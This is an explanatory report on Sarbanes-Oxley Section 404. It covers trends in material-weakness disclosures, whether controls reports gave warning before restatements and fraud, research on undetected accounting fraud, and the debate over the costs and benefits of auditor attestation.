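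The SEC gave the public 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment, and at the end of October opponents were still urging the agency to withdraw the plan. In early December 2026 the plan was still a proposal, and the 2020 thresholds remained in force.

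## How many companies report material weaknesses, and do the reports give warning?

By the SEC's count, 4.5 percent of large accelerated filers, 14.2 percent of accelerated filers and 39.5 percent of non-accelerated filers reported that their internal controls were not effective for fiscal 2024. Each of these companies had at least one material weakness, a flaw that could let a material error into the accounts. Investors would benefit most from hearing about a weakness before the accounts turn out to be wrong, but in two studies of companies that later corrected their accounts, only about a third had an unfavorable controls report in time.

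### The record since 2004

The longest series comes from Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023), which covers fiscal 2004 to 2022. The table adds the SEC's figures for 2023 and 2024, and two figures for 2025 from Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a newer review from Audit Analytics' parent company. The first three percentage columns show the share of companies whose managers called their controls ineffective. The last shows the share of auditors' opinions on controls that were adverse.

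| Fiscal year | Large accelerated | Accelerated | Non-accelerated | Adverse auditor opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | – | – | 15.8% |
| 2006 | 6.8% | 12.9% | – | 9.7% |
| 2007 | 4.7% | 10.8% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| 2010 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 29.8% | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 3.8% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 6.0% |
| 2018 | 4.7% | 11.6% | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| 2020 | 3.8% | 9.6% | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| 2022 | 5.8% | 17.7% | 38.0% | 7.6% |
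| 2023 | 6.5% | 17.8% | 43.0% | – |
| 2024 | 4.5% | 14.2% | 39.5% | – |
| 2025 | 3.8% | – | 37.3% | – |

Counts differ slightly between sources. The SEC reports that 40.9 percent of non-accelerated filers had ineffective controls in 2022, so part of the jump in 2023 comes from the change of source. Figures for the same year also change between editions of Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. The rate of adverse auditor opinions for 2015 is 5.3 percent in an earlier edition and 6.2 percent in the 2023 edition, perhaps because some companies file late or amend their reports.

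Among companies with an auditor's attestation, the share reporting material weaknesses fell steeply until 2010 and then rose part of the way back. Among small companies, it rose from about a quarter to about two fifths by 2014 and has stayed near that level. Across all companies, the share of adverse reports rose from 10.8 percent for 2006 to 24.6 percent for 2021, mostly because thousands of small companies began to file. In 2022, non-accelerated filers accounted for 1,428 of the 1,740 adverse reports.

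The accelerated class is the hardest to follow over time because the 2020 revenue test moved many low-revenue companies out of it. It still includes some emerging growth companies, and its high rates since 2022 may partly reflect which companies are left.

Special purpose acquisition companies, the shells that had to correct their accounting for warrants, distorted the figures for 2021, when 82.1 percent of shell companies reported ineffective controls. But shells don't explain why the rate for small companies is so high. Even if all the shells in the 2022 data were non-accelerated filers, leaving them out would lower that class's rate only from 38 to about 36 percent.

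### What the weaknesses are, and how long they last

The most common problem is a shortage of trained accountants, which appeared in 67.6 percent of management's adverse reports for 2022. Of those reports, 57.8 percent cited a failure to divide duties among enough people, such as when one clerk approves, pays and records the same bills. Ideagen found inadequate accounting staff or training in 83.6 percent of adverse management reports for 2025.

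Adverse auditor opinions tend to be more specific than the adverse reports that managers file without an auditor. For 2022, 54.5 percent of the auditor opinions cited computer systems, slightly more than cited staffing, and 23.3 percent cited the way the company recorded its sales. No area of accounting came up in more than 9 percent of the managers' reports. An investor in an exempt company will often learn that it has too few accountants, but not which of its figures are most likely to be wrong.

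Large companies usually report material weaknesses for only a year or two, while many small companies report them year after year. The SEC looked at companies that reported ineffective controls for 2024 and had also filed reports for the three years before. Among these, 69.1 percent of non-accelerated filers had reported ineffective controls in all four years, compared with 29.7 percent of accelerated filers and 11.1 percent of large accelerated filers. About a quarter of all non-accelerated filers with four years of reports had reported ineffective controls every year, so investors learn little new from the fourth such report.

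By a rough estimate from the SEC's percentages, about a third of the large accelerated filers that reported a weakness for 2023 reported one again for 2024. The share was a little over half for accelerated filers and about three quarters for non-accelerated filers. The estimate ignores companies that changed class or stopped filing.

A falling rate of adverse reports can mean that weak companies have left the market. In 2005 and 2006, more than 80 percent of the companies that dropped off the list of adverse reports had repaired their controls. In each year from 2011 to 2019, more than half had filed no further report on their controls. In 2022, 248 companies dropped off because they had improved and 367 because they filed nothing, including 143 shell companies. Ideagen attributes the decline in the past two years mainly to newer companies leaving, with shells accounting for about a third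 of the decline. For 2025, 76 percent of management's adverse reports came from companies that had also reported a weakness the year before, the highest share in 20 years.

### What the fall to 2010 could mean

The share of auditor opinions that were adverse fell from 15.8 percent for 2004 to 3.5 percent for 2010. The simplest explanation is that controls improved. Companies spent heavily on repairs in the first years, and most of those that stopped receiving adverse opinions in 2005 and 2006 had fixed their problems. Cooley PubCo (2018), a law firm's blog, suggests that the auditor's check brought some discipline. About half of the fall came by fiscal 2006, when auditors were still applying the strict AS2, so the looser 2007 standard can't explain that part.

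The share of adverse reports was also bound to be high in the first year because every report was a company's first. On average, first reports are about three times as likely to be adverse as later ones.

Some companies may also have learned to fix weaknesses before the end of the year. Management assesses the controls as of the last day of the fiscal year, so a weakness found in March and fixed by November may not appear in the assessment. In 2004 many companies finished their assessments too late to fix much, but in later years they and their auditors could start earlier. The SEC warns that its figures for large accelerated and accelerated filers may understate how many had a weakness at some point, because some weaknesses may have been fixed before the year ended. Congress wanted companies to make such repairs, but investors can't learn from the annual assessment that the controls were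 poor until November. The annual reports don't show how much of the fall came from these repairs.

Another possibility is that auditors were missing weaknesses or grading them too gently. In 2009 the PCAOB criticized the way auditors were applying AS5, and the SEC soon afterwards raised the possibility that they were failing to find or report weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox tested this in the 2015 version of their study, using opinions for fiscal 2010 to 2013. The predicted rate of later adverse opinions was 2.0 percent for an audit firm that inspectors had rarely faulted (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent for one they had often faulted (the 90th). The study also indicates that the often-faulted firms got better at spotting bad controls, so they had probably been missing real weaknesses before.

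Insufficient testing seems to have been a bigger problem than auditors underrating known weaknesses. In the inspections that DeFond and Lennox studied, 17 percent of audits had too little testing of controls, and only 2 percent misjudged how serious a known weakness was. But inspectors in those years mainly checked whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence, and none of their reports criticized a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion. They could easily have missed cases where auditors underrated a weakness.

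On this evidence, repairs probably explain much of the fall up to 2006, and missed weaknesses some of the fall after 2007. The rate rose again once inspectors became stricter, but only to between 4 and 8 percent, at most about half the level of the first two years. Doubts remained in 2015, when the PCAOB's Jeanette Franzel asked academics to study whether auditors were finding and disclosing all material weaknesses (cited in Calvin 2017, a doctoral dissertation).

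### Why management and the auditor almost never disagree

In the data the SEC used for its 2026 proposal, management and the auditor disagreed in only two of the cases where both conclusions were available. Investors will therefore learn almost nothing from comparing the two reports.

The rules make it pointless for management to disagree publicly with the auditor. If management's report leaves out a material weakness that the auditor has found, the auditor must disclose the omission in its own report and notify the audit committee in writing. If managers called the controls effective anyway, the auditor would contradict them in the same filing. Managers can still argue with the auditor about how serious a flaw is, but they do so before either report comes out.

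Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls* summarizes the best evidence on that earlier stage, which comes from Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham. Their samples from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005 include flaws that never became public. Auditors found 72 percent of the control flaws. When managers found a flaw, they often graded it as less severe than the auditor did. Many companies with clean opinions also had numerous lesser flaws, so the public reports show only part of what the auditor found.

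These figures come from the years of heaviest testing, when AS2 had auditors check a great many controls. Some managers may have left the search to them, so the auditors' share could be smaller today. The researchers also counted control flaws of every kind, most of them probably much less serious than a material weakness. Even so, given their results, managers probably would not have reported the same things without an auditor.

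The SEC notes that managers may also strengthen their controls before an auditor finds anything, simply because they expect to be checked. In 2022, 28 percent of companies receiving their first auditor's opinion on controls got an adverse one, compared with 7.6 percent of all audited companies. Many of the newcomers were young and growing fast, which explains some of the gap. Companies that had been audited before would also have had time to fix the problems earlier auditors had found.

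The check itself may therefore partly explain why the companies that the SEC now proposes to exempt have low rates of both material weaknesses and restatements.

### How many restating companies had given warning

If a company restates its accounts because its controls were poor, the weakness must have existed while the accounts were wrong. Researchers can therefore check whether the company disclosed it in its controls reports from those years.

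*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines restating companies that the researchers could identify as having had weak controls when their accounts were wrong. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness during that time. The rest, and their auditors, had said the controls were effective. That share fell over time, so the researchers suggest that the drop in reported weaknesses may not reflect better controls.

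Companies were less likely to admit an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to admit it if they were in poor financial health, had earlier reporting problems, had recently changed managers or auditors, or had an auditor that put in more effort. Some of this pattern suggests a conflict of interest, since a company about to sell shares has a reason to prefer a clean report. The finding on large audit firms is less certain because, as Rice and Weber caution, auditors also influence whether a restatement happens at all.

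Even in the first year, some companies reported weaknesses late. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that reported material weaknesses for 2004 only in an amended report with 344 that reported them in the original. The late reporters were more likely to be large, to use one of the biggest audit firms and to need to restate their accounts. In some cases, the weakness probably came to light because the accounts had already proved wrong.

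*The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls over financial reporting* (2022), by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella, looks at the auditor's opinion alone. It compares 53 audited companies that restated their accounts between 2005 and 2018 with 53 whose accounts were clean. According to GAO, 34 percent of the restating companies had received an adverse opinion during the period of the error or the year before. The other 66 percent had a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem was public. About 6 percent of the companies with clean accounts had an adverse opinion, 28.3 percentage points lower than the restating group. These shares represent only 18 restating companies and 3 clean ones, so the 34 percent could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. But it is close to Rice and Weber's figure, even though this study used a different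 sample and a longer period.

*Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, used the PCAOB's confidential inspection data, which included flaws that companies never published. It found that an important and neglected reason auditors miss so many flaws is that they fail to identify the controls that matter, and so never test them. Weak incentives and a lack of expertise in auditing controls also contributed.

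Because these studies start from companies that restated, they make the reports look worse than they are. A company that reported a weakness, hired better accountants and never published a wrong figure isn't in the sample, although its report served its purpose. Rice and Weber say their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

### A warning can be informative and still miss most cases

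GAO reports two findings that seem to conflict. Binod Guragi and Paul Hutchinson (2019) found that companies reporting material weaknesses were more likely to restate, with a stronger link at companies subject to the auditor's check. A 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality found that reports of ineffective controls do not predict restatements. The table below shows how such reports can be linked to restatements and still predict them poorly. It assumes 1,000 audited companies, of which 30 will restate. This 3 percent rate is an invented round number between the SEC's recent rates for large accelerated and accelerated filers. The shares with an adverse opinion, 34 and 6 percent, come from the 2022 study, and results are rounded to whole companies.

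| | Later restate | Do not restate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse opinion on controls | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Favorable opinion on controls | 20 | 915 | 935 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A company with an adverse opinion has a 15 percent chance of restating (10 out of 65), against 2 percent for a company with a favorable one (20 out of 935). An adverse opinion is therefore a serious sign for investors, since the risk is about seven times as high. But two thirds of the restatements come from companies with favorable opinions, because there are so many more of them, and 55 of the 65 companies with an adverse opinion never restate.

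Those 55 opinions need not be mistakes, since a company can have a material weakness without any error in its accounts.

The signal is weaker still for small companies. Around 400 in every 1,000 non-accelerated filers report ineffective controls, and about 60 restate a given year's accounts. Even if all 60 had first reported ineffective controls, only 15 percent of the companies reporting them would go on to restate.

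The reports disclose weaknesses far more reliably after a restatement than before one. The Center for Audit Quality found that 97 percent of the controls reports issued within a year of a material restatement's announcement disclosed at least one material weakness. That is unsurprising, because a restatement is one of the main indicators of a weakness under AS5. Warnings are about as rare before a fraud as before a restatement. They precede almost 30 percent of the frauds that surface, according to Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud*.

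### What happens to companies that admit a weakness

Companies might report more of their weaknesses if they faced consequences for hiding them. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu tested whether companies do face consequences in a 2015 paper, which the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarizes. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement. Another 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak, and the remaining 211 never did. Of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at either point, about 30 percent had given warning, close to Rice and Weber's earlier result.

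The researchers then compared what happened to the companies that had given warning and those that had not, adjusting for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction, among other things. They looked at four consequences:

| After a restatement | Companies that had reported a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% more likely |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% more likely |
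| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% more likely |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% more likely |

The evidence on SEC action was weaker than the rest. But companies that had not reported weaknesses earlier did no worse on any of the four measures than those that had, even when there were signs that the misstatement was deliberate. The paper's explanation is that managers whose company reported a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the problem, as managers who certified bad controls as effective still can. The earlier report also helps the SEC find cases it is likely to win.

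Another explanation is that the companies that gave warning were in worse shape. Rice and Weber's earlier study found that troubled companies, and those with past reporting problems, are more likely to admit a weakness. Such companies may also be more likely to attract lawsuits and fire their managers, whatever they disclose. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they could not randomly choose which companies gave warning.

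Auditors also have a reason to avoid adverse opinions on internal controls. DeFond and Lennox cite research finding that companies are more likely to dismiss an auditor that has issued one. Inspections create an opposing incentive, because audit staff who do badly in them can lose pay and promotions.

Weber said he was only mildly surprised that companies were not punished for failing to report weaknesses, but much more surprised that companies that did report them were. He and his colleagues wanted stricter enforcement, and they argued that a false statement about controls already breaks federal law. They conceded that enforcement would be hard because judging controls takes so much discretion. To punish a manager for a wrong conclusion, the SEC would have to show that the conclusion was unreasonable when the manager reached it.

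The main counterargument is that investors reward companies for repairing a weakness, through a lower cost of capital. The 2015 study can't measure that reward because all the companies in it ended up restating. A manager deciding whether to disclose a weakness doesn't know whether a restatement will follow, and disclosure may prompt the repair that prevents one. For a large company that can fix the problem within a year, disclosure may well be worthwhile. The incentive is weaker for a small company that can't afford another accountant. Only 15 percent of the companies that reported ineffective controls for 2021 reported effective controls for 2022.

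## Did Section 404 reduce accounting fraud?

No study has shown that Section 404 reduced accounting fraud, and the available data may be too weak to settle the question. Companies correct their published accounts far less often than they did in 2006, but few of those corrections involved fraud, and the number that did may not have fallen. The best direct evidence is that companies with weak company-wide controls are more likely to be hiding a fraud. Better controls could therefore prevent some fraud, but other parts of the Act had the same aim and took effect in the same years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Section 404.

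### Error, misstatement and fraud

A misstatement is anything wrong or missing in the accounts. Most misstatements are errors, such as a misread accounting rule. A misstatement is fraud if someone made it to deceive and it is large enough to matter to investors. Suppose the tool importer records a sale in December for goods it shipped in January. The correction would look the same whether the clerk misread the date or the finance chief told her to use the wrong one.

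Intent is therefore the hardest part to establish. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, point out that only a court can prove it, and that all the cases they study settled before a court ruled, partly because directors' insurance does not cover executives whom a court convicts. Most counts of corporate fraud are counts of allegations, and the totals depend on who makes them. From 2001 to 2014, the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors filed about 220 securities class actions a year.

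These counts also include only the frauds that someone caught. If a law halved the amount of fraud and doubled the chance of catching it, the number of cases would not change. Congress hoped Section 404 would both reduce fraud and make it easier to catch. The count depends on the SEC's budget and attention too, so it can rise in a year when companies are behaving better or fall when they are behaving worse.

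### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in 2001. After Enron, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists, directors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) had good reason to scrutinize their accounts. The researchers counted the frauds begun by the end of November 2001 that came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies with assets above $750 million.

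If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients, then the rate detected at those clients is the true rate for both groups. Dividing the rate detected at the other companies by this true rate gives the share of fraud that is normally detected. The counts below are calculated from the totals and ratios in the paper.

| Type of case | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally detected |
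|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatement, clerical errors excluded | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities class action | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The researchers trust the top two rows most, because new auditors were best placed to find those problems. Together, the two rows give a detection rate of one third (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45 percent).

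The researchers compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures of fraud or likely fraud and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. In 2004 to 2006, once the scrutiny had faded, the two groups' rates of exposure no longer differed significantly. The estimate of hidden fraud assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is surely false, but this error biases the estimate downward. The small numbers are a bigger problem, since the top row is based on seven Andersen clients.

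In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that investors later took to court. If only a third of frauds surface, the true figure is about 10 percent, with a range of 7 to 14. This definition of fraud is broad enough to include Sotheby's, the auction house, which failed to tell shareholders that some of its revenue came from price fixing. In 35 percent of the cases in the researchers' earlier data, the company also hid some other illegal act. Section 404 covers controls over the accounts and would not have stopped most of these cases.

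Dyck and colleagues also estimate that the whole Act would pay for itself if it cut the share of companies committing fraud by about one percentage point, say from 10 percent to 9. Their range for that share is seven points wide, so the Act could easily have prevented enough fraud to cover its cost without the change being visible in the data. Most of the frauds behind the estimate also began before the first controls reports, so it reflects the fraud Section 404 was meant to reduce and doesn't measure the section's effect.

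### Fewer restatements, but about as much known fraud

Restatements are easier to count than frauds. Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* found 10,479 from 2003 to 2012. The Center for Audit Quality's report of the same name found 5,793 over the next ten years, for a total of about 16,300. The Center, whose members are audit firms, also paid for Scholz's study. The count in the Center's own report declines steadily until 2022, so it must leave out the wave of corrections by shell companies in 2021.

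The yearly figures below come from Scholz up to 2012. Later figures come from Audit Analytics' *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022), Bloomberg Law's *Company Accounting Error Fixes Return to Pre-SPAC Boom Levels* (2024) and, for 2024, law professor Cunningham's congressional testimony in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025). All of them draw on Audit Analytics' database, though Scholz removed some duplicates.

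| Year | Restatements |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 856 |
| 2005 | 1,600 |
| 2006 | 1,784 |
| 2009 | 711 |
| 2012 | 738 |
| 2020 | about 380 |
| 2021 | 1,470 (about 340 without shell companies) |
| 2022 | 458 |
| 2023 | 430 |
| 2024 | 479 |

Section 404 helped cause the 2006 peak in restatements, because companies preparing their first controls reports found old mistakes and had to correct them. But Scholz lists several other causes. In February 2005 the SEC published a letter on how to account for leases, and about 16 percent of that year's restatements involved leases. About 7 percent of the 2006 restatements corrected backdated stock options, which companies had dated to an earlier day when the share price was lower. In September 2006 SEC staff also told companies to add up small errors across several years, which made more errors big enough to correct.

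The 2021 peak in restatements had almost nothing to do with controls. Special purpose acquisition companies, and companies they had taken public, made 77 percent of that year's restatements. More than 600 of these concerned warrants and followed the SEC staff's statement in April. More than 500 later ones concerned shares that investors could hand back for cash. Without these companies' restatements, the total would have fallen by 10 percent from 2020.

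Part of the long decline in restatements came from a drop in the number of companies filing financial reports with the SEC, from more than 10,000 in 2010 to about 7,300 in 2020. But the share of companies restating also fell, from 13.6 percent in 2006 to 4.8 percent in 2020, and the corrections became milder. In 2005, 61 percent of restatements lowered the company's reported income, compared with 36 percent in 2012.

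Cunningham, a critic of auditor attestation, sees continuing restatements as a sign that the Act has not materially reduced reporting errors. He also argues that documenting controls takes auditors' time away from difficult accounting judgments. Restatements rose 10 percent in 2024 but were still little more than a quarter of their 2006 peak. That decline weakens his claim about errors, but his argument that Section 404 may not have caused the decline is stronger.

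Very few restatements involve known fraud. Scholz found it in 2 percent of restatements from 2003 to 2012. The Center for Audit Quality found it in 3 percent of those from 2013 to 2022, and in 7 percent of the ones that corrected material errors. A study by Mary Fischer and David Shumburger, which GAO cites, identified fraud in 312 of 18,797 restatements (1.7 percent) between 1995 and 2020. Scholz warns that these figures depend on public information, so some deliberate misstatements are counted as errors.

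Known fraud was involved in 2 percent of the 10,479 restatements in the first decade, or about 210 cases, and 3 percent of the 5,793 in the second, or about 175. Total restatements fell by 45 percent, while those with known fraud fell by perhaps a sixth. Even that small fall is uncertain because both percentages are rounded. The number of companies also shrank, so the rate of known fraud per company may not have fallen at all. The decline was mostly in honest errors, or at least errors that nobody could show were dishonest.

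### What controls can stop, and what managers can override

Controls work best against people who cannot give orders to everyone else. Suppose a branch manager at the tool importer wants to invent a sale to meet a target. If different people handle orders, shipping records and payments, and the accounts staff match every sale to all three, the manager must forge several documents or recruit several colleagues. Someone will also notice that the customer never pays.

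The importer's finance chief has an easier way to falsify the accounts. At the end of the quarter, he can tell an accountant at head office to add one entry to the combined books that moves some costs into a later year. The entry never passes through the branch controls, so the accounts will be false even if those controls all work perfectly. Auditors call this management override, and WorldCom's false entries were an example.

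Experts disagreed about whether internal controls could reduce accounting fraud. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) summarizes the main positions. Just before the Act, a panel on the effectiveness of audits declined to recommend that auditors test controls, because it was unclear that strong controls would reduce fraud by managers. In 2005 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants warned that even effective controls could not be relied on to stop false reporting by senior managers. Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant and partner at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), argued that controls have "little to no effect against collusion", which he saw in nearly every major accounting fraud. Harvey Goldschmid, then an SEC commissioner, thought that strong controls significantly deterred managers from committing fraud.

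In AS5, the PCAOB told auditors to look for company-wide controls that make it harder for executives to override other controls, such as internal auditors who are independent of the finance chief, checks on unusual accounting entries, and accountants skilled enough to recognize a false entry. These controls can't stop a determined chief executive, but they can increase the number of people who would have to cooperate in a fraud or keep quiet about it.

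A control that forces a finance chief to involve two more accountants in a fraud also creates two more possible witnesses, which may make the fraud more likely to come out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of them, and that detection did not rely on investors, the SEC or auditors. People with access to inside information were more likely to come forward. The link to internal controls is an inference from cases that nearly all predate Section 404, and nobody has tested it on the controls reports themselves.

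### The 127 frauds

Donelson, Ege and McInnis tested whether weak controls are associated with fraud by top managers. They examined 14,093 audit opinions on controls for fiscal years ending between November 2004 and December 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse. They then identified 127 accounting frauds that surfaced between 2005 and 2010, using settled class actions and government enforcement cases that alleged intent. In 115, the complaint named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

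The researchers counted a fraud only if it surfaced between one week and three years after the auditor's report, because an auditor who has just learned of a fraud will naturally call the controls weak. The average gap was 526 days. Of the 127 frauds, 36 followed a report of a material weakness, and 91 did not.

They measured the risk by pairing 1,406 adverse opinions with opinions on similar companies that never reported a weakness. Fraud later surfaced after 2.49 percent of the adverse opinions (about 35 cases) and 0.92 percent of the others (about 13), so it was 2.7 times as likely to surface at a company with a weakness. A separate analysis of the full sample, which adjusted for company size, losses, mergers and other differences, found a smaller effect. A weakness added 1.24 percentage points to an average risk of 1.6 percent. The American Accounting Association's (2017) announcement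 of the published version put the increase at 80 to 90 percent over companies in general.

The risk of fraud was higher after an adverse opinion but still low. No fraud surfaced within three years after more than 97 percent of these opinions. Ege said that such reports foreshadow fraud "only infrequently", but he thought investors should still pay attention to them.

The kind of weakness mattered more than the number. Only company-wide weaknesses, most often a shortage of competent accountants, were linked to fraud, while those confined to one account or process, such as the recording of sales, were not. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the same area as a reported problem. If a weakness were merely a sign of dishonest managers, one would expect the reports to predict later frauds and lies told outside the accounts as well, but they predicted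 only frauds already in progress. Donelson and colleagues conclude that poor company-wide controls give managers the opportunity to cheat anywhere in the accounts.

A reported weakness might instead make a fraud easier to find, by attracting lawyers or making the next audit tougher. The researchers checked this in several ways. Only three of the 36 complaints mentioned the reported weakness, and leaving those out did not change the result. Companies with weaknesses also scored more than twice as high on an index that uses published figures to flag likely manipulation, whether or not anyone has caught it. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it supports the view that these companies committed more fraud.

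### Why prediction is not prevention

If weak controls gave managers the opportunity to commit fraud, repairing those controls should have removed it. The paper includes one rough test of this. In 18 of the 35 matched cases, the company later got a clean opinion on its controls before the fraud came to light. Surprisingly, those frauds took longer to surface than the other 17. The researchers suggest that some companies may have done just enough to satisfy the auditor. Timing also skews the comparison, because a fraud that surfaces within months leaves no time for another opinion, so the cases with a later clean opinion were bound to be the slower ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether repairs reduce fraud.

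Showing that Section 404 prevented fraud would require comparing companies that had to follow it with similar companies that did not, but all the companies in this study had an auditor's opinion. Because fraud is so rare, the best comparisons of that kind look at restatements and disclosed weaknesses. If the rule cut the chance of a detected fraud by a fifth, from 1.6 percent to 1.3 percent, a study would need about 22,000 companies in each group to be reasonably sure of noticing the difference by the usual statistical standards. Only about 7,300 companies in total reported to the SEC in 2020. Following the same companies for many years helps less than it seems to, because one fraud often lasts several years.

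### What a clean opinion can miss

False figures can get past tested controls, as they did at the food company Kraft Heinz. In its 2017 annual report, the company said its controls were effective, and its auditor, PwC, agreed. In June 2019 the company restated its accounts and reported material weaknesses, including one in its accounting for supplier contracts. According to the SEC's 2021 settlement with the company, from late 2015 to the end of 2018 purchasing staff recorded supplier discounts before the company had earned them, and kept false or misleading contracts to support the figures. The restatement removed $208 million of improper cost savings, spread over nearly 300 transactions.

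A control that compares each discount with its contract does little good when the contract is misleading. The people who had savings targets to meet, and therefore an incentive to cheat, also supplied the evidence that others checked. The case also shows how hard it can be to distinguish error from fraud. Kraft Heinz paid $62 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the SEC's fraud charge against the company required only negligence, not intent.

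### Enforcement cases and the fraud examiners' survey

Two other sources seem to show a stronger link between weak controls and fraud, but both start from frauds that someone had already found. GAO reviewed 55 accounting cases that the SEC announced in 2022 and 2023. In 47 of them the company had weak controls or had made materially misleading statements, and 37 of the 47 involved fraud. That category is so broad that almost any accounting case would fit it. GAO dropped 42 of its original 97 cases, including any in which the violations occurred before 2019, so the sample leaves out the frauds that took longest to come out. It also contains no companies with weak controls and honest accounts, which are far more common.

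The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds they have investigated. According to GAO, the association's 2024 report listed a lack of internal controls as the most common contributing factor, at 32 percent, followed by override of existing controls at 19 percent. These are the examiners' opinions, and their cases cover workplace fraud in general, including bribery and employee theft, which is a very different problem from a chief executive inventing revenue.

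In the association's *Report to the Nations* (2020), poor "tone at the top", meaning the example that senior managers set, was the main risk factor in 22 percent of financial statement frauds but only 8 percent of thefts. Override was the main factor in 22 percent of cases committed by managers and 15 percent of those committed by ordinary employees. This fits what Donelson and his colleagues found. Missing checks explain a lot of theft, while false accounts depend more on the people in charge.

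### What else changed at the same time

Even a clear fall in fraud would be hard to credit to Section 404, because the Act and events around it changed several other things:

- **Officers' certifications.** These began in August 2002, more than two years before the first controls reports.
- **Inspection of auditors.** The PCAOB's inspections also covered audits of the accounts at companies exempt from attestation.
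- **Longer sentences.** The Act raised the maximum prison term for mail and wire fraud from 5 to 20 years, and created a securities fraud offense with a maximum of 25.
- **SEC resources.** The Act authorized $776 million for the SEC for fiscal 2003, far more than it had been getting.
- **Audit committees and independence.** Audit committees took over hiring the auditor, who could no longer sell the company many consulting services.

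Some of these should deter fraud, others should expose more of it, and several should do both. The business cycle matters too, since companies start more frauds in booms, and the Act came just after one. Andersen's collapse also frightened the remaining auditors, independently of the Act.

Cunningham suspects that the officers' certifications and stronger audit committees did more to reduce fraud than the controls audits, because officers, not auditors, are usually the culprits. This is plausible, but he can't separate the effects either. Scholz credits the certifications and the controls reports together for the extra restatements of 2003 to 2005. CFO Dive, a trade publication, describes the effect of official supervision in the decade after 2013 as inconclusive.

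The case that Section 404 helped is strongest for ordinary errors. Restatements surged as the first controls reports came in, then fell and became less serious, and companies could find and fix the weaknesses behind many of them. There is also a reasonable case that Section 404 reduced fraud by employees and middle managers, but it rests mostly on reasoning about how controls work. Weak company-wide controls make fraud by top executives, the kind that led to the Act, more likely. Strengthening those controls therefore probably prevents some of it, but no one has been able to say how much.

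## Were the benefits worth the costs to companies and investors?

Nobody has added up all the costs and benefits, but for large, established companies the benefits were probably worth the cost, at least after the 2007 reform made the audits cheaper. For small companies they often weren't, and some stopped being public companies to avoid the expense. Regulation seems to explain only a small part of the halving in the number of listed US companies since the 1990s, though critics blame the Act for it.

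### The case against and the case for

Roberta Romano, a law professor, argued in 2005 that the Act may have met a political need but would do little to protect investors. Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein warned in 2006 of a "litigation time bomb". All three also objected that Congress was taking over company law, which the states had traditionally written. The fears about litigation did not come true. According to *SOX after Ten Years*, investors' lawsuits rose from 2002 to 2004, then fell back to their earlier level. Only 15 of 1,293 Delaware court decisions from 2002 to 2012 mentioned the Act, and none held a director liable for breaching it.

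The complaint about cost has lasted longer. At a House hearing in June 2025, Cunningham said that the number of public companies in the United States had fallen from about 6,500 to about 4,000 since the Act passed, while the number of large private companies had grown from about 2,000 to 12,000. He called regulatory cost one significant reason among several for the change.

Frank Watanabe, who testified alongside Cunningham, runs Arcutis Biotherapeutics, a maker of skin treatments with 350 employees. He said attestation had cost the company about $11 million since 2021. Arcutis came under the rule when its float passed $700 million, dropped out two years later, and came back in 2024. It kept its costly systems running in between because it expected to need them again. The items Watanabe listed, a doubled audit fee and about $500,000 a year of outside help, come to perhaps $1.6 million a year,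 so his total must include other costs, such as staff time.

Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, defended the Act at the same hearing. Coates is a Harvard law professor, a former senior SEC official and a coauthor of the ten-year review. In his view, the Act is a disclosure law, which costs less than ordering companies to run their controls in a particular way. He argues that more reliable accounts made capital cheaper, and that audit fees have stayed roughly flat since 2012, adjusted for inflation. He also cites a group of more than 45 asset managers, led by the Council of Institutional Investors, that called attestation "an important driver of confidence in the integrity of financial statements".

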